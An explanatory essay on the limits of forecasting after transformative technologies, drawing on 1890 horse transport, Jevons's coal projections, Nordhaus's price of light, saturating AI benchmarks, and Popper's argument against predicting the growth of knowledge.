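# Forecasting a world after a transformative technology from knowledge available before it

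## What a forecast takes from the present

Forecasting the world after a transformative technology means using what people know now to describe a society that the technology has already reshaped. This is hard partly because distant numbers are always hard to guess. These forecasts also pose a particular difficulty, because forecasters rely on the quantities people currently measure, the relationships they have observed and the concepts they have, and a large enough technology can eliminate some of those quantities, create new ones and change the relationships.

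Every forecast, whether a spreadsheet or a hunch, has roughly the same parts. Its variables are the quantities it tracks, such as coal burned per year or hours of human work. Its relations are the rules that link one variable to another, such as that people buy less coal when it gets more expensive. Its parameter values are the numbers that make a relation definite, such as how much less coal people buy. It also has a list of possible outcomes, to which the forecaster assigns probabilities. The forecaster builds these parts from the information set, which is everything they know and can use on the date of the forecast. The information set is always bigger than the model because forecasters exclude most of what they know as irrelevant, sometimes mistakenly.

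In probability notation, a forecast is $P(A \mid I)$, the probability of an outcome $A$ given the information set $I$. Someone has to be able to describe $A$ before anyone can assign it a probability, a requirement the notation doesn't show.

Here, a transition means a technology-driven change large enough to alter which variables describe a society and how those variables relate to each other. Size alone isn't enough. After a plague that kills a third of a population, the survivors still count harvests, rents and wages, and the old rule that scarce labour commands higher pay may work better than ever. Farming was a transition because foragers had no yield per field, no land rent and no granary to tax. Industry was another. The usual candidate for the next is advanced AI, meaning systems able to do most of the work that people do. Hours of human work are now a fair guide to how much an economy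 produces, but they might not be after such a change.

The question has a fairly short history. Karl Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, argued on logical grounds that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge by scientific means. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. The wording is Ulam's summary, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own. The term comes from mathematics, where a function near an essential singularity comes as close as you like to every possible value, so you can't extrapolate from its behaviour on the approach. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, tied the singularity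 to the arrival of minds more capable than ours and made it a claim about the limits of prediction.

### A transport forecast from 1890

A small transition, confined to how people and goods move around a city, shows the parts of a forecast failing one at a time. Imagine a forecaster in 1890 who wants to know what transport will look like in 1920 in a growing city of one million people. The obvious thing to count is horses. The number needed to carry passengers is

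$$H = \frac{N \times r}{k}$$

where $N$ is the population, $r$ the rides each resident takes in a year and $k$ the passengers one horse can carry in a year.

Decent parameter values were available. New Yorkers took 297 rides a head in 1890 on horsecars, the horse-drawn trams of the period, according to Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*. For London there is Gordon, in *The Horse World of London*, a survey published in 1893, and a newspaper extract from Gordon credits the city's largest omnibus company with ten thousand horses and 101 million passengers a year, or about 10,000 passengers per horse. Round the first figure to 300 and the city needs 30,000 horses. (A horse pulls about twice as much on rails, so putting a New York tram figure together with a London omnibus figure overstates the herd. Nothing below depends on it.)

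Now for 1920. Let the population double in thirty years, as it slightly more than did in ten large American cities between 1870 and 1900, on Morris's figures. Let income per head rise by half, which is about what thirty years at the average American pace of the nineteenth century would give. Rides depend on income through one more relation:

$$r = 300 \times \left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^{e}$$

Here $y/y_0$ is income relative to 1890, and $e$ measures how strongly travel responds to income. With $e = 1$, rides rise in proportion to income, to 450 per person, and the city needs 90,000 horses. Those horses would produce nearly two million pounds of manure a day, at the rate of 22 pounds per horse given in 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple*, an article on New York's transport pollution. A forecaster who is unsure about $e$ and tries values from 0.5 to 1.5 would get a range of about 73,000 to 110,000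 horses.

This forecast was reasonable. In the same ten American cities, the number of teamsters, or wagon drivers, rose by 328 percent while the population rose by 105 percent, so reliance on horses was growing per head as well as in total. In London, Gordon found that omnibuses had increased by 17 percent in three years. But New York's last horsecar ran in 1917, and a New York version of the forecast, despite its careful range, would have predicted a herd that did not exist.

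### Four separate faults

The horse is one example of a variable that later disappeared. New York's traffic counts showed more cars than horses for the first time in 1912. In London, *London's 110,000 Horses*, published in the trade paper Commercial Motor, reported that the big omnibus company was shedding 60 horses a week, a rate that would remove 10,000 horses in a little over three years. A government answer in Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament, put horse-drawn vehicles at 8.2 percent of the London traffic counted in 1927 and 2.2 percent in 1937. Passenger transport stopped using horses before freight did. In 1937 the railway companies' horses still hauled 32.9 percent of the tonnage those companies carried by road from their inner London stations, down from 57.6 percent five years before.

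A variable can "vanish" without reaching zero if it no longer helps predict what the forecaster cares about. Someone in 1890 who predicted the 1937 figure exactly would have known that about one London vehicle in forty-five would be horse-drawn, but nothing about the other forty-four.

Those forty-four introduce the opposite fault, variables that did not yet exist. The price of petrol is one. Petroleum was on sale in 1890, mainly as lamp oil, but it did not belong in a table of city transport. Even people who expected motor vehicles could not have said what would power them. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, describes alcohol, other biofuels and electricity as contenders at that stage.

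Parking is a better case because people did count a precursor to it, the cabstand. Gordon reports that London had 600 cabstands with room for an average of eleven vehicles each, or about 6,600 places. But drivers waited for fares at cabstands, and the figures would not have suggested that cities would one day ration kerb space for empty private vehicles left there all working day. A forecaster in 1890 also had no series of car sales to extend. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912.

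A third fault lies in the relations. The forecaster's $e$ came from a world in which an omnibus went at about five miles an hour. For anyone who depended on it, an hour's ride each way kept home within five miles of work, however rich the rider became. At twenty miles an hour the same hour reaches twenty miles, and the area within reach grows sixteenfold. The same rise in income can then go with a much larger rise in distance, and the old value of $e$ is no use. (These speeds are for illustration. Morris says that the amount of travel "skyrocketed" with the car, but gives no figures for distance at each level of income.)

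Railways increased the need for horses, though one might have expected them to reduce it. Morris explains that nearly everything sent by rail needed one horse to collect it and another to deliver it, and that railways tended to own the largest herds in the cities. Two generations of experience had therefore taught people that more mechanical transport meant more horses. With the motor truck, it meant fewer. A longer and better record of the railway age would only have made a forecaster more confident in the wrong relation.

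The fourth fault, which the first three more or less guarantee, is that the forecaster's list of possible outcomes omits the one that occurs. In 1890 a sensible list might have included a larger city, a denser one, one strung out along its tram and railway lines, or one choked by its own traffic. Higher density seemed likely, as New York's rose from 39,183 people per square mile in 1800 to 90,366 in 1900, even as American cities spread outwards. The list would not have included the car suburb, which is low-density housing, away from any line, whose residents drive to nearly everything. The car suburb isn't an extreme value of anything the forecaster was tracking, and describing it requires reference to cars, fuel, parking and the new relation between income and distance.

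The forecaster is probably less to blame for missing the suburb than for missing the car. Karl Benz had patented a motor car in 1886, so the forecaster could have known about the car even though the model left it out. The Attic of Gallimaufry holds that by the turn of the century people widely predicted that motor vehicles would take over much of the world's transport. The page cites little for this, but it is plausible. A wider search of existing knowledge would have corrected part of the forecast. Predicting the suburb would have taken several more steps of reasoning, each uncertain, from the car to the habits of people who had grown up with it.

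### The prediction of 1894

In a famous version of this story, *The Times* predicted in 1894 that nine feet of manure would bury every street in London within fifty years. The prediction seems to have no original source. The earliest known telling is *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), an article by Stephen Davies for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation. Davies names neither the writer nor the issue of the newspaper. The Attic of Gallimaufry looked for an earlier reference and found none. Morris repeats the tale as fact but moves the deadline to 1950, and adds an unnamed New Yorker who expected droppings to reach Manhattan's third-storey windows by 1930. 99% Invisible removed the story from its own article after finding some details "unsubstantiated".

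Much the same is true of the related story that an international planning conference in New York in 1898 gave up after three days because delegates despaired of solving the manure problem. Some such meeting apparently took place, but nobody has produced its minutes.

Manure was a real nuisance, and Gordon reports London stable owners "growling" about it. They had once earned threepence a horse a week from it, but by the early 1890s many gave it away or paid to have it removed. There is no evidence that anyone at the time extended the trend to nine feet of manure and despaired. This matters a little because people tell the story to show that forecasters foolishly extend straight lines, whereas the forecaster in the constructed example did nothing foolish and still missed everything of interest.

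### Wrong numbers and wrong parts

The range from 73,000 to 110,000 horses reflects uncertainty inside a model. The forecaster doesn't know $e$ and carries that uncertainty through to the answer. Better data would narrow the range. This kind of uncertainty can be large and can produce real shocks. The price of manure went from positive to negative within the horse economy, without any new technology, and the number of London's cabs fell slightly between 1888 and the early 1890s while the number of omnibuses multiplied. A good model of horse transport could have accommodated both changes.

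Whether the model has the right parts is another matter, and no range for $e$ covers it. Let $w$ be the forecaster's probability that the parts are right, and $M$ the proposition that they are. Then for any claim $A$ about 1920,

$$P(A) = w\,P(A \mid M) + (1-w)\,P(A \mid \text{not } M).$$

The model supplies $P(A \mid M)$ but nothing for the last term. Suppose the forecaster is 90 percent sure of the parts ($w = 0.9$) and, granting them, 90 percent sure that the herd will fall within the range. The first term is then 0.81 and the second is between 0 and 0.1, so the overall probability is between 0.81 and 0.91. That range is tolerable, provided the 90 percent for $w$ was sensible. In hindsight it was far too high, and more observations of horses would have done little to correct it.

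Now suppose $A$ is the claim that most residents will drive a car to work. The model contains no cars, so its first term is zero or meaningless, and the answer depends entirely on $1-w$ and on a conditional probability that the forecaster has no method for finding. The questions people most want to ask about the world after a transition tend to be of this second kind.

### When, and what then

People often run together two forecasts that can succeed or fail separately: when a transition will arrive, and what the world will be like afterwards. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* has a grim illustration, a nuclear bomb wired to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay. Nobody can say when it will go off, and everybody can say that the result will be devastation. (The same page adds that one could be sure of anguished public discussion afterwards and quite unsure what legislators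 would do, so "afterwards" is not a single question either.)

In the reverse case, someone in 1890 could have correctly predicted that cars would first outnumber horses on New York's streets in 1912 and still have had no idea of the car suburb. A date forecast needs only a threshold that people can already state and a trend towards it. Vinge had both. He expected intelligence greater than human within thirty years, largely because of steady progress in computer hardware. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the same essay, he also called the event a point where "our old models must be discarded". The two claims are consistent because the hardware trend belonged to the world before the event, where the old models still worked.

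## Variables that disappear or change their meaning

A generation before the imaginary forecaster of 1890, the economist William Stanley Jevons took on a similar task. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he asked how long Britain could keep growing on cheap coal. Coal was about the best variable anyone could have tracked. It heated houses, smelted iron and drove factories, railways and steamships. As late as 1900 it met more than 95 percent of the United Kingdom's energy demand, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019), so coal tonnage was a rough measure of the country's total energy use.

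### The projection for 1961

Good figures were scarce. The government had collected returns from the mines only since 1854, and the first of them came out eight million tons above the highest earlier estimate. Jevons therefore had ten years of data from which to look a century ahead. Over those ten years output, which he treated as consumption, grew by an average of 3.26 percent a year, and between the boom years of 1854 and 1861 it grew by 3.7 percent. He settled on 3.5 percent, a rate that doubles consumption about every twenty years. Starting from 83.6 million tons in 1861, consumption in year $t$, in millions of tons, is

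$$C(t) = 83.6 \times 1.035^{\,t-1861}$$

which comes to 2,607.5 million tons in 1961.

British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287.4 million tons, according to the Colliery Guardian's *Output and Value of Fuel in 1913* (1915), while the formula gives 500 million for that year. In 1961 the deep mines produced 181.9 million tons, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. That figure excludes coal dug at the surface, but in July 1961 the minister responsible had told Parliament to expect "not far short of 190 million tons" from the industry that year (also in Hansard). The projection for 1961 was about fourteen times too high.

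Jevons drew up the table to show that the growth in it was impossible, so it would be a mistake to score it as a failed forecast. He added up consumption from 1861 to 1970 and got roughly 100,000 million tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83,000 million tons within 4,000 feet of the surface, and the deepest mine of the day went down about 2,500 feet, so the growth had to stop. The exact stock hardly mattered, since 50% more coal would delay the peak by perhaps one generation.

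Jevons's actual forecast was that growth would slow noticeably well within a century, and that the price of fuel would rise, perhaps within a lifetime, enough to threaten Britain's lead in manufacturing and trade. He expected Britain to lose crude iron-making first, to cheaper producers in Pennsylvania. In the preface to the second edition (1866), he complained of readers who thought he meant the seams would be emptied "like a coal-cellar". He called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and said his concern was that coal would become expensive.

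He made one numerical forecast, which was that if the check came within half a century, consumption by then would probably be four times its level when he wrote. Output in 1913 was 3.3 times that of 1863, a respectable result for a fifty-year forecast from ten years of data.

### Why he dismissed the substitutes

Jevons devoted a whole chapter to whether something else might replace coal, and he began it with a more general variable than coal. Physicists had established over the previous twenty or thirty years that heat, light, electricity and motion can be turned into one another. Jevons called the common quantity "force", where we would say energy, and asked which natural sources could supply it.

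A usable source, he argued, must deliver as much power as people want, when and where they want it. Wind met none of these conditions. An ordinary windmill produced at most seven horsepower, so the Dowlais Ironworks, whose engines produced 7,308, would need a thousand large windmills and would still stand idle in a calm. Replacing the country's coal with timber would take forests two and a half times the area of the United Kingdom. Water power was steady and cheap where there was a good natural fall, but factories had to move to the water, and in textile mills steam already supplied nearly six times as much power as water. Electricity had to be generated, most cheaply by a steam engine.

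This was sound work on the facts of 1865, but it went wrong on petroleum. Jevons granted that petroleum was better than coal for many purposes and could replace it. But it cost about £15 a ton, more than forty times the 7 shillings a ton that an engineer he cites had used as the cost of coal for a mill. He also took petroleum to be "the Essence of Coal", distilled from it underground. On that view, there had to be far less petroleum than coal, and more petroleum would only mean a faster drain on the coal. Geologists now trace most petroleum to the remains of marine organisms, so the amount of coal in the ground is no guide to the amount of oil.

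Jevons had little basis for a better estimate. He had to work with the price of the time, and the large trade in petroleum was only a few years old, so its record gave little indication of eventual supply. A more cautious writer might have left the supply unknown instead of assuming, as Jevons did, that it was small, but would still have had no way to estimate it for 1961.

Dionysius Lardner was a less careful forecaster than Jevons, but he came closer to the outcome, because coal has given way to other sources. In the 1840 edition of his popular treatise on the steam engine, which Jevons quotes, Lardner promised that "other and more powerful mechanical agents" would supersede coal, and pointed to electricity and magnetism. Jevons thought this inexcusable in a scientific man. Lardner did treat electricity as a source of power, when it only carries power from a source, and he put British coal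 consumption at 16 million tons a year, when Jevons's back-calculation for 1840 gives 39 million. I can see no test that a reader in 1865 could have used to prefer Lardner's forecast.

Jevons also allowed that people might one day collect sunbeams, or detect "some source of force now unknown". He had a good reply. Britain happened to be unusually rich in coal, and there was no reason to expect it to be unusually rich in whatever came next. A new source of power would therefore end its special advantage just as surely as dear coal would. This made his conclusion about Britain's lead much sturdier than his conclusion about coal, because it held whether or not a substitute turned up. (It still assumed that the lead rested on fuel, and not on, say, skill or capital.)

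### Coal after 1913

Later writers disagree about how accurate Jevons's forecasts were. Clark and Foster (2001), in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, judge him badly wrong, chiefly because he underrated substitutes such as petroleum. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) argues that he correctly foresaw the fate of British coal. Both have a case because they are assessing different claims. British coal output peaked within half a century and Britain lost its industrial lead, but the coal industry did not end the way *The Coal Question* led readers to expect.

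In 2025 British mines produced 120,000 tonnes of coal, and coal met 0.8 percent of the country's energy demand and generated none of its electricity, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026). The same publication gives an official 2024 estimate that mining companies could still economically recover 2,991 million tonnes from underground, enough to last about 25,000 years at the 2025 rate. The rising cost of deep mining may well have helped oil and gas win customers, but most of the demand for coal disappeared while plenty of it remained.

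The meaning of coal imports also changed. Hull had imagined ships bringing American coal to Britain once British seams ran low. Jevons called such a trade "a commercial impossibility and absurdity", because coal-driven manufacturing paid for everything Britain imported. According to Our World in Data, Britain has imported more coal than it has produced every year since 2001, and in 2025 the United States supplied 68 percent of its coking coal imports. Jevons was right about an economy that ran on coal, but Britain now runs mostly on other sources of energy and can import coal much as it imports copper.

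Coal tonnage, like the number of horses in London's traffic, stopped being a useful guide to Britain's prosperity even though it never reached zero. Coal met about 90 percent of the country's energy demand in 1950, almost half in 1970 and less than 3 percent in 2023. If Jevons had been told in 1865 that the figure for 2025 would be 120,000 tonnes, he would surely have concluded that the country would be ruined.

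### The price of light

Some variables keep their name and importance while their content changes. Real income is the most important example, because people use it to compare how well off different generations are. It is money income divided by a price index. The index is supposed to track the price of the same things over time, which is difficult when those things change. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) used the case of artificial light to measure how large the resulting error can get.

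William Nordhaus, an economist, chose lighting because the service people get from it, illumination, is the same whatever supplies it. He estimated how efficiently successive lighting technologies turned fuel into light and built a price index on that basis going back to Babylonian times. In outline the calculation is

$$p_{\text{light}} = \frac{p_{\text{fuel}}}{\eta}$$

where $p_{\text{fuel}}$ is the price of a unit of fuel (a pound of candles, say, or a kilowatt-hour of electricity) and $\eta$ is the amount of light that a unit of it yields.

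A conventional price index can miss the change. Suppose a penny's worth of candle gives 10 units of light, and a penny's worth of oil in a new lamp gives 100. Light has become 90 percent cheaper. But a statistician might follow the price of candles until the switch and the price of lamp oil after it, and join the two series so that there is no break. If neither price has moved, the index will show no change, because the whole fall in the price of light happened at the switch, and joining the series removes it.

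Nordhaus found that conventional measurement had understated growth in the output of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Over about 190 years, that is an error of 3.6 to 4 percent a year, larger than the growth rate of most economies.

The effect on real income as a whole depends on how many other goods resemble light. If a constant fraction $s$ of spending goes on goods whose output is understated by a factor $F$, then growth in real income is understated by a factor of about $F^{s}$. With $F = 1200$, in the middle of Nordhaus's range, lighting alone, at one percent of spending, would raise true income growth over the two centuries by only 7 percent. If a tenth of all spending were like lighting, true growth would be double the recorded figure, and if a third were, it would be more than ten times the recorded figure. Nordhaus concludes that the growth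 of real wages and output "may have been significantly understated". His caution is justified, because lighting is probably an extreme case and nobody can repeat the exercise for goods like medical care, which has no single unchanging characteristic to price.

The problem is worse for a forecaster than for a historian. Suppose someone in 1800 correctly predicted the rise in real income that official statistics would show two centuries later. By Nordhaus's estimates, that person might still be wrong about living standards by a factor of two or of ten, and could not tell which from the forecast. The forecaster would also have no basket of goods to price because, as Nordhaus points out, most of what people now consume includes things that nobody produced in 1800, and some that nobody had conceived of. Economic models of a world after AI have the same ambiguity, because they mostly give their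 results as growth in real output.

### Measures of AI progress

Forecasts about AI rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems used to score models, but benchmarks have lately stopped being useful within a year or two. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Further improvements in models can no longer raise the score.

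Those two percentages come from different versions of the problem set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The rise is far too large for the change of problems to explain, but someone who had forecast the score on the original set now has no directly comparable score to check the forecast against.

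SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, failed in a different way. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set of 500, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly without having seen the answers might therefore score only about 84 percent, and a higher score could partly reflect memorized answers. OpenAI competes on the benchmark, so it is not a neutral judge, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) also rates it "Flawed".

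The time horizon was supposed to be a more durable measure of AI ability. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has skilled people do a range of tasks, records how long they take, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Because the result is a length of time, it has no ceiling of 100 percent. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. But METR needs tasks long enough that the model sometimes fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

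A forecast of the horizon one year after METR tested that model depends heavily on the doubling time used. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 89 days, the rate METR had measured since 2024, it reaches about 275 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If it doubles about every 196 days, the rate for the whole series since 2019, it reaches 58 hours, or about a week and a half of work. The difference would matter greatly to anyone who employs programmers, but METR could not reliably distinguish the two horizons with its present tasks.

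Unlike the horse, the ability these tests measured hasn't gone away. Models still differ in it, and testers can write longer and harder problems. But linking a new test to an old one requires models that get middling scores on both. When the best score rises from 5 percent to nearly 100 in fourteen months, few models do, and an error in the link carries into every later measurement, as it does in a price index.

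### Would a more general variable have helped?

One objection is that the forecasters counted the wrong things. Jevons should have projected energy instead of coal, and a household budget from 1800 should have listed light instead of candles. This is partly right, since people kept using energy and light.

For coal, we can roughly estimate how much forecasting total energy use instead would have reduced the error. Coal's share of British energy was around 90 percent in 1950 and almost half in 1970, so it was presumably between the two in 1961. If the 190 million tons expected for that year supplied only half the country's energy, total use was equivalent to 380 million tons of coal (ignoring imports, exports and stocks, which don't matter at this precision). The 3.5 percent projection gives 2,607.5 million. Switching from coal to energy therefore cuts the error from fourteenfold to about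 sevenfold, and by less if coal's share was higher. Energy use would have lasted as a variable, but the forecast would still have been wrong because the growth rate did not last.

Switching to a more general variable also discards much of what people wanted to know. According to Our World in Data, coal mining employed 1.19 million people in 1920, more than one worker in twenty, and 699 people in 2019. Even a perfect forecast of total energy would not have included those jobs. General variables tend to last through a transition because they leave out the details that the transition changes.

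A forecaster also has to choose beforehand how general a variable to use. Coal can be replaced by fuel, then energy, then the useful work that engines get from energy, and finally the goods and services that the work provides. Jevons knew that coal use and useful work could change at different rates, since he expected engineers to get at least three times as much work from a ton of coal. He generalized from coal to energy, which a writer in 1820 could not have done because physicists had not yet worked out the concept. Similarly, nobody in 1800 measured light in lumens. Nordhaus picked lighting out of the whole household budget with two centuries of hindsight, because the service had stayed the same.

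A forecaster can ask in advance what people want a thing for, and whether they would mind getting it from another source. Omnibus passengers didn't care about horses, and mill owners didn't care about coal as such. This rule is useful for excluding some bad variables, but it leaves several candidates. Our forecaster of 1890 could have replaced horses with rides, miles travelled, or the area a person could reach in an hour. Only the last points towards the car suburb, and I doubt that anything known in 1890 would have singled it out. The rule also covers only wants that people already have. And as Jevons found, a forecaster with the right general variable still has to list its possible sources from the ones they know.

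METR's time horizon is an attempt to replace scores on particular tests with a more general measure, hours of skilled human work. That unit may also become impossible to measure. Victorian engineers rated engines in horsepower, and the unit outlasted the working horse because engineers had defined it as a fixed amount of work per minute, which they could measure without an animal. An hour of skilled work has no such definition, so METR has to find people who can do the task and time them. If a transition leads people to stop doing that kind of work, eventually nobody will be practised enough to time.

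## Why undiscovered knowledge cannot be put into a forecast

Jevons allowed that people might one day find a source of power unknown in 1865. He could not include it in his table of future consumption, because the table needed quantities and dates. Popper thought that more careful forecasting could not solve this problem. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, for the strictly logical reason that nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it.

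### The argument of 1957

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws or patterns from which one can work out its next stages. Marx's forecast that capitalism must give way to socialism was a leading example. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
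3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The first step in Popper's argument is a factual claim. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, supports it with the discovery of antibiotics, and Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it. To apply to the future, the claim must also mean that knowledge will keep growing and keep affecting history. Popper considered this extremely likely on the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. His case against forecasting history therefore cannot be purely logical, because it starts from a very modest forecast about history.

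Most of the dispute concerns the second step. Popper's short defence of it is that if knowledge grows at all, we can't know today what we will learn only tomorrow. He thought this argument sound but admitted that it was not a proof. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, if someone in 1957 had understood what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would have belonged to the knowledge of 1957.

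The first two steps do not fully support the third, because knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing all of it. Popper recognizes this in a passage that Naimisha Forest quotes, where he limits the refutation to developments that the growth of knowledge may affect and says that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The refutation therefore does not rule out a forecast that a tax cut will raise spending, other things being equal.

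Unconditional forecasts are harder to make. Popper held that astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, whereas modern society is none of these.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the knowledge of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food. (Malthus described hunger more as a pressure already at work than as a coming disaster.) The case fits Popper's argument, but it can't show that the error was unavoidable, because a forecaster can also miss information that was already available, as the imaginary forecaster of 1890 did with Benz's motor car.

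### Why the slogan is weaker than the proof

People often shorten the second step to a slogan, that to predict a discovery is to make it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the slogan is true only by definition. Set notation makes the objection easy to see. Let $K_1$ be everything people know now and $K_2$ everything they will know at some later date. The new knowledge is

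$$N = K_2 \setminus K_1$$

which means whatever is in $K_2$ but not in $K_1$. Obviously no member of $N$ is in $K_1$. But the definition doesn't show that $N$ has any members, and it doesn't stop people from knowing things *about* $N$ today, such as that it will contain a cure for some disease. Mises Wire compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will fail some questions, because nobody can know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to. The professor's reason is true, and a student might still get full marks.

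A mistake by the physicist Albert Michelson shows why the gap matters. In 1894 he declared that physicists had already found all the more important fundamental laws and were most unlikely ever to replace them, in a passage Zender quotes in some online reading notes. He could have accepted the slogan and still held this view, because he was claiming that $N$ would contain nothing fundamental. It took relativity and quantum mechanics to refute him.

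A determinist could also object that if physical laws fix everything that happens, a good enough calculator could perhaps work out today every result that scientists will ever reach. Popper told Horgan, in *The Popper Paradox*, that determinism would let someone who knew enough physics and chemistry predict what Mozart will write tomorrow. The slogan doesn't rule out such a calculator, because the calculator would already have every discovery, so $N$ would be empty and there would be nothing left to predict.

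In *The Open Universe* (1982), Popper set out a proof meant to show that no predictor can calculate its own future results before it reaches them. He had published an early version in 1950. He grants the predictor everything a determinist could ask for, including true laws, full data about the starting conditions and no errors of calculation. The predictor can be a scientist or a machine, but it is a physical thing and needs time to work, so it finishes the calculation only after the event has happened.

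A much simplified version shows why self-prediction is special. Suppose a machine starts writing a complete account at nine o'clock of the state it will be in at noon, finishes at eleven, and keeps the account in memory. Its state at noon then includes the account, so the account has to describe itself as well as the rest of the machine. If the account has $n$ symbols and the rest of the machine takes $m$ symbols to describe, the account needs $n + m$ symbols, which is more than it has. The machine therefore can't have finished the account at eleven.

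This version isn't conclusive, because it assumes that the machine can't abbreviate, and programmers do write short programs that print their own text. Another argument for a similar conclusion avoids this problem. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a device built to act against any prediction of its behaviour revealed to it. For example, a simple circuit could keep a lamp off at noon if it receives the prediction "on at noon", and light it if the prediction is "off". Nothing about the lamp is random, yet a predictor that has to reveal its answer to the lamp will always be wrong.

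The predictor could be right about the lamp if it kept its answer secret. But it can't keep a prediction about itself secret from itself, and a society that publishes forecasts of its own research has much the same problem. Takacs claims more generally in a preprint that even a fully deterministic agent cannot predict its own future states.

If the proof works, it also follows that no predictor can make $N$ empty by calculating everything in advance. Popper applied the proof to whole societies of interacting predictors, so pooling all the world's scientists and computers would not help. McDonough traces Popper's confidence in the second step to a belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too messy for long-range prediction. That may describe Popper's outlook, but the proof can't depend on it, because Popper grants the determinist a clockwork world in the proof and uses the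 result to argue for indeterminism.

The proof rules out only a method of self-prediction that is complete and never fails. Individual self-predictions can still be correct, as when a chemist says she will finish an assay on Thursday and does.

### Inventing the wheel by describing it

The best-known illustration of the slogan is in chapter 8 of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes with dismay that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

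MacIntyre limits the conclusion to radically new concepts. He needs this limit because many discoveries involve no such concept, and some of those have been predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated Neptune's position from Newton's mechanics and oddities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found it there in 1846. Both men already had the concept of a planet. The physicist David Deutsch gave another example in *Against Bayesianism*, a podcast interview with Walker. Around 1870, when by Deutsch's account nobody knew whether Antarctica was land or frozen sea, Jules Verne argued in a novel that it must be land. He reasoned that icebergs break off from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and there were far more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North.

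MacIntyre's narrower claim about concepts is worth keeping, unlike the broad claim that discoveries cannot be predicted. One could defend the broad claim by saying that Adams and Le Verrier discovered Neptune by calculation and that the astronomer at the telescope only confirmed it. But that defence counts every successful prediction as a discovery, which makes the claim useless as a guide to what people can predict.

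It was logically possible for a forecaster in 1890 to reason from the motor car to the car suburb, which required no concept as new as the wheel was to MacIntyre's cave-dwellers. The impossibility of predicting undiscovered knowledge therefore doesn't excuse missing it. How many later discoveries can be reached from existing concepts is partly an experimental question, and a vintage language model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, might help answer it.

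### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for a conclusion that follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. He uses "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can yet know. Popper used "prophecy" for any unconditional forecast, including legitimate ones such as an eclipse forecast, which Deutsch would call a prediction.

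Deutsch gave Walker the example of a forecast of energy production made in 1900. It would have left out nuclear energy, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that anyone could draw power from it. Even if someone had magically told the forecaster about nuclear power, the forecast would still have missed the effects of later ideas. The forecaster would naturally have concluded that fossil fuels would decline by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. Deutsch says this would also have been wrong, because the forecaster couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

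The example is a little unfair to people in 1900. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel, *The World Set Free*, in 1914, more than two decades before anyone knew that uranium nuclei could split. He took the idea from what scientists were saying about radium. He had the details wrong (his bombs go on exploding for days), but he was right that people would find a way to release the energy in atoms.

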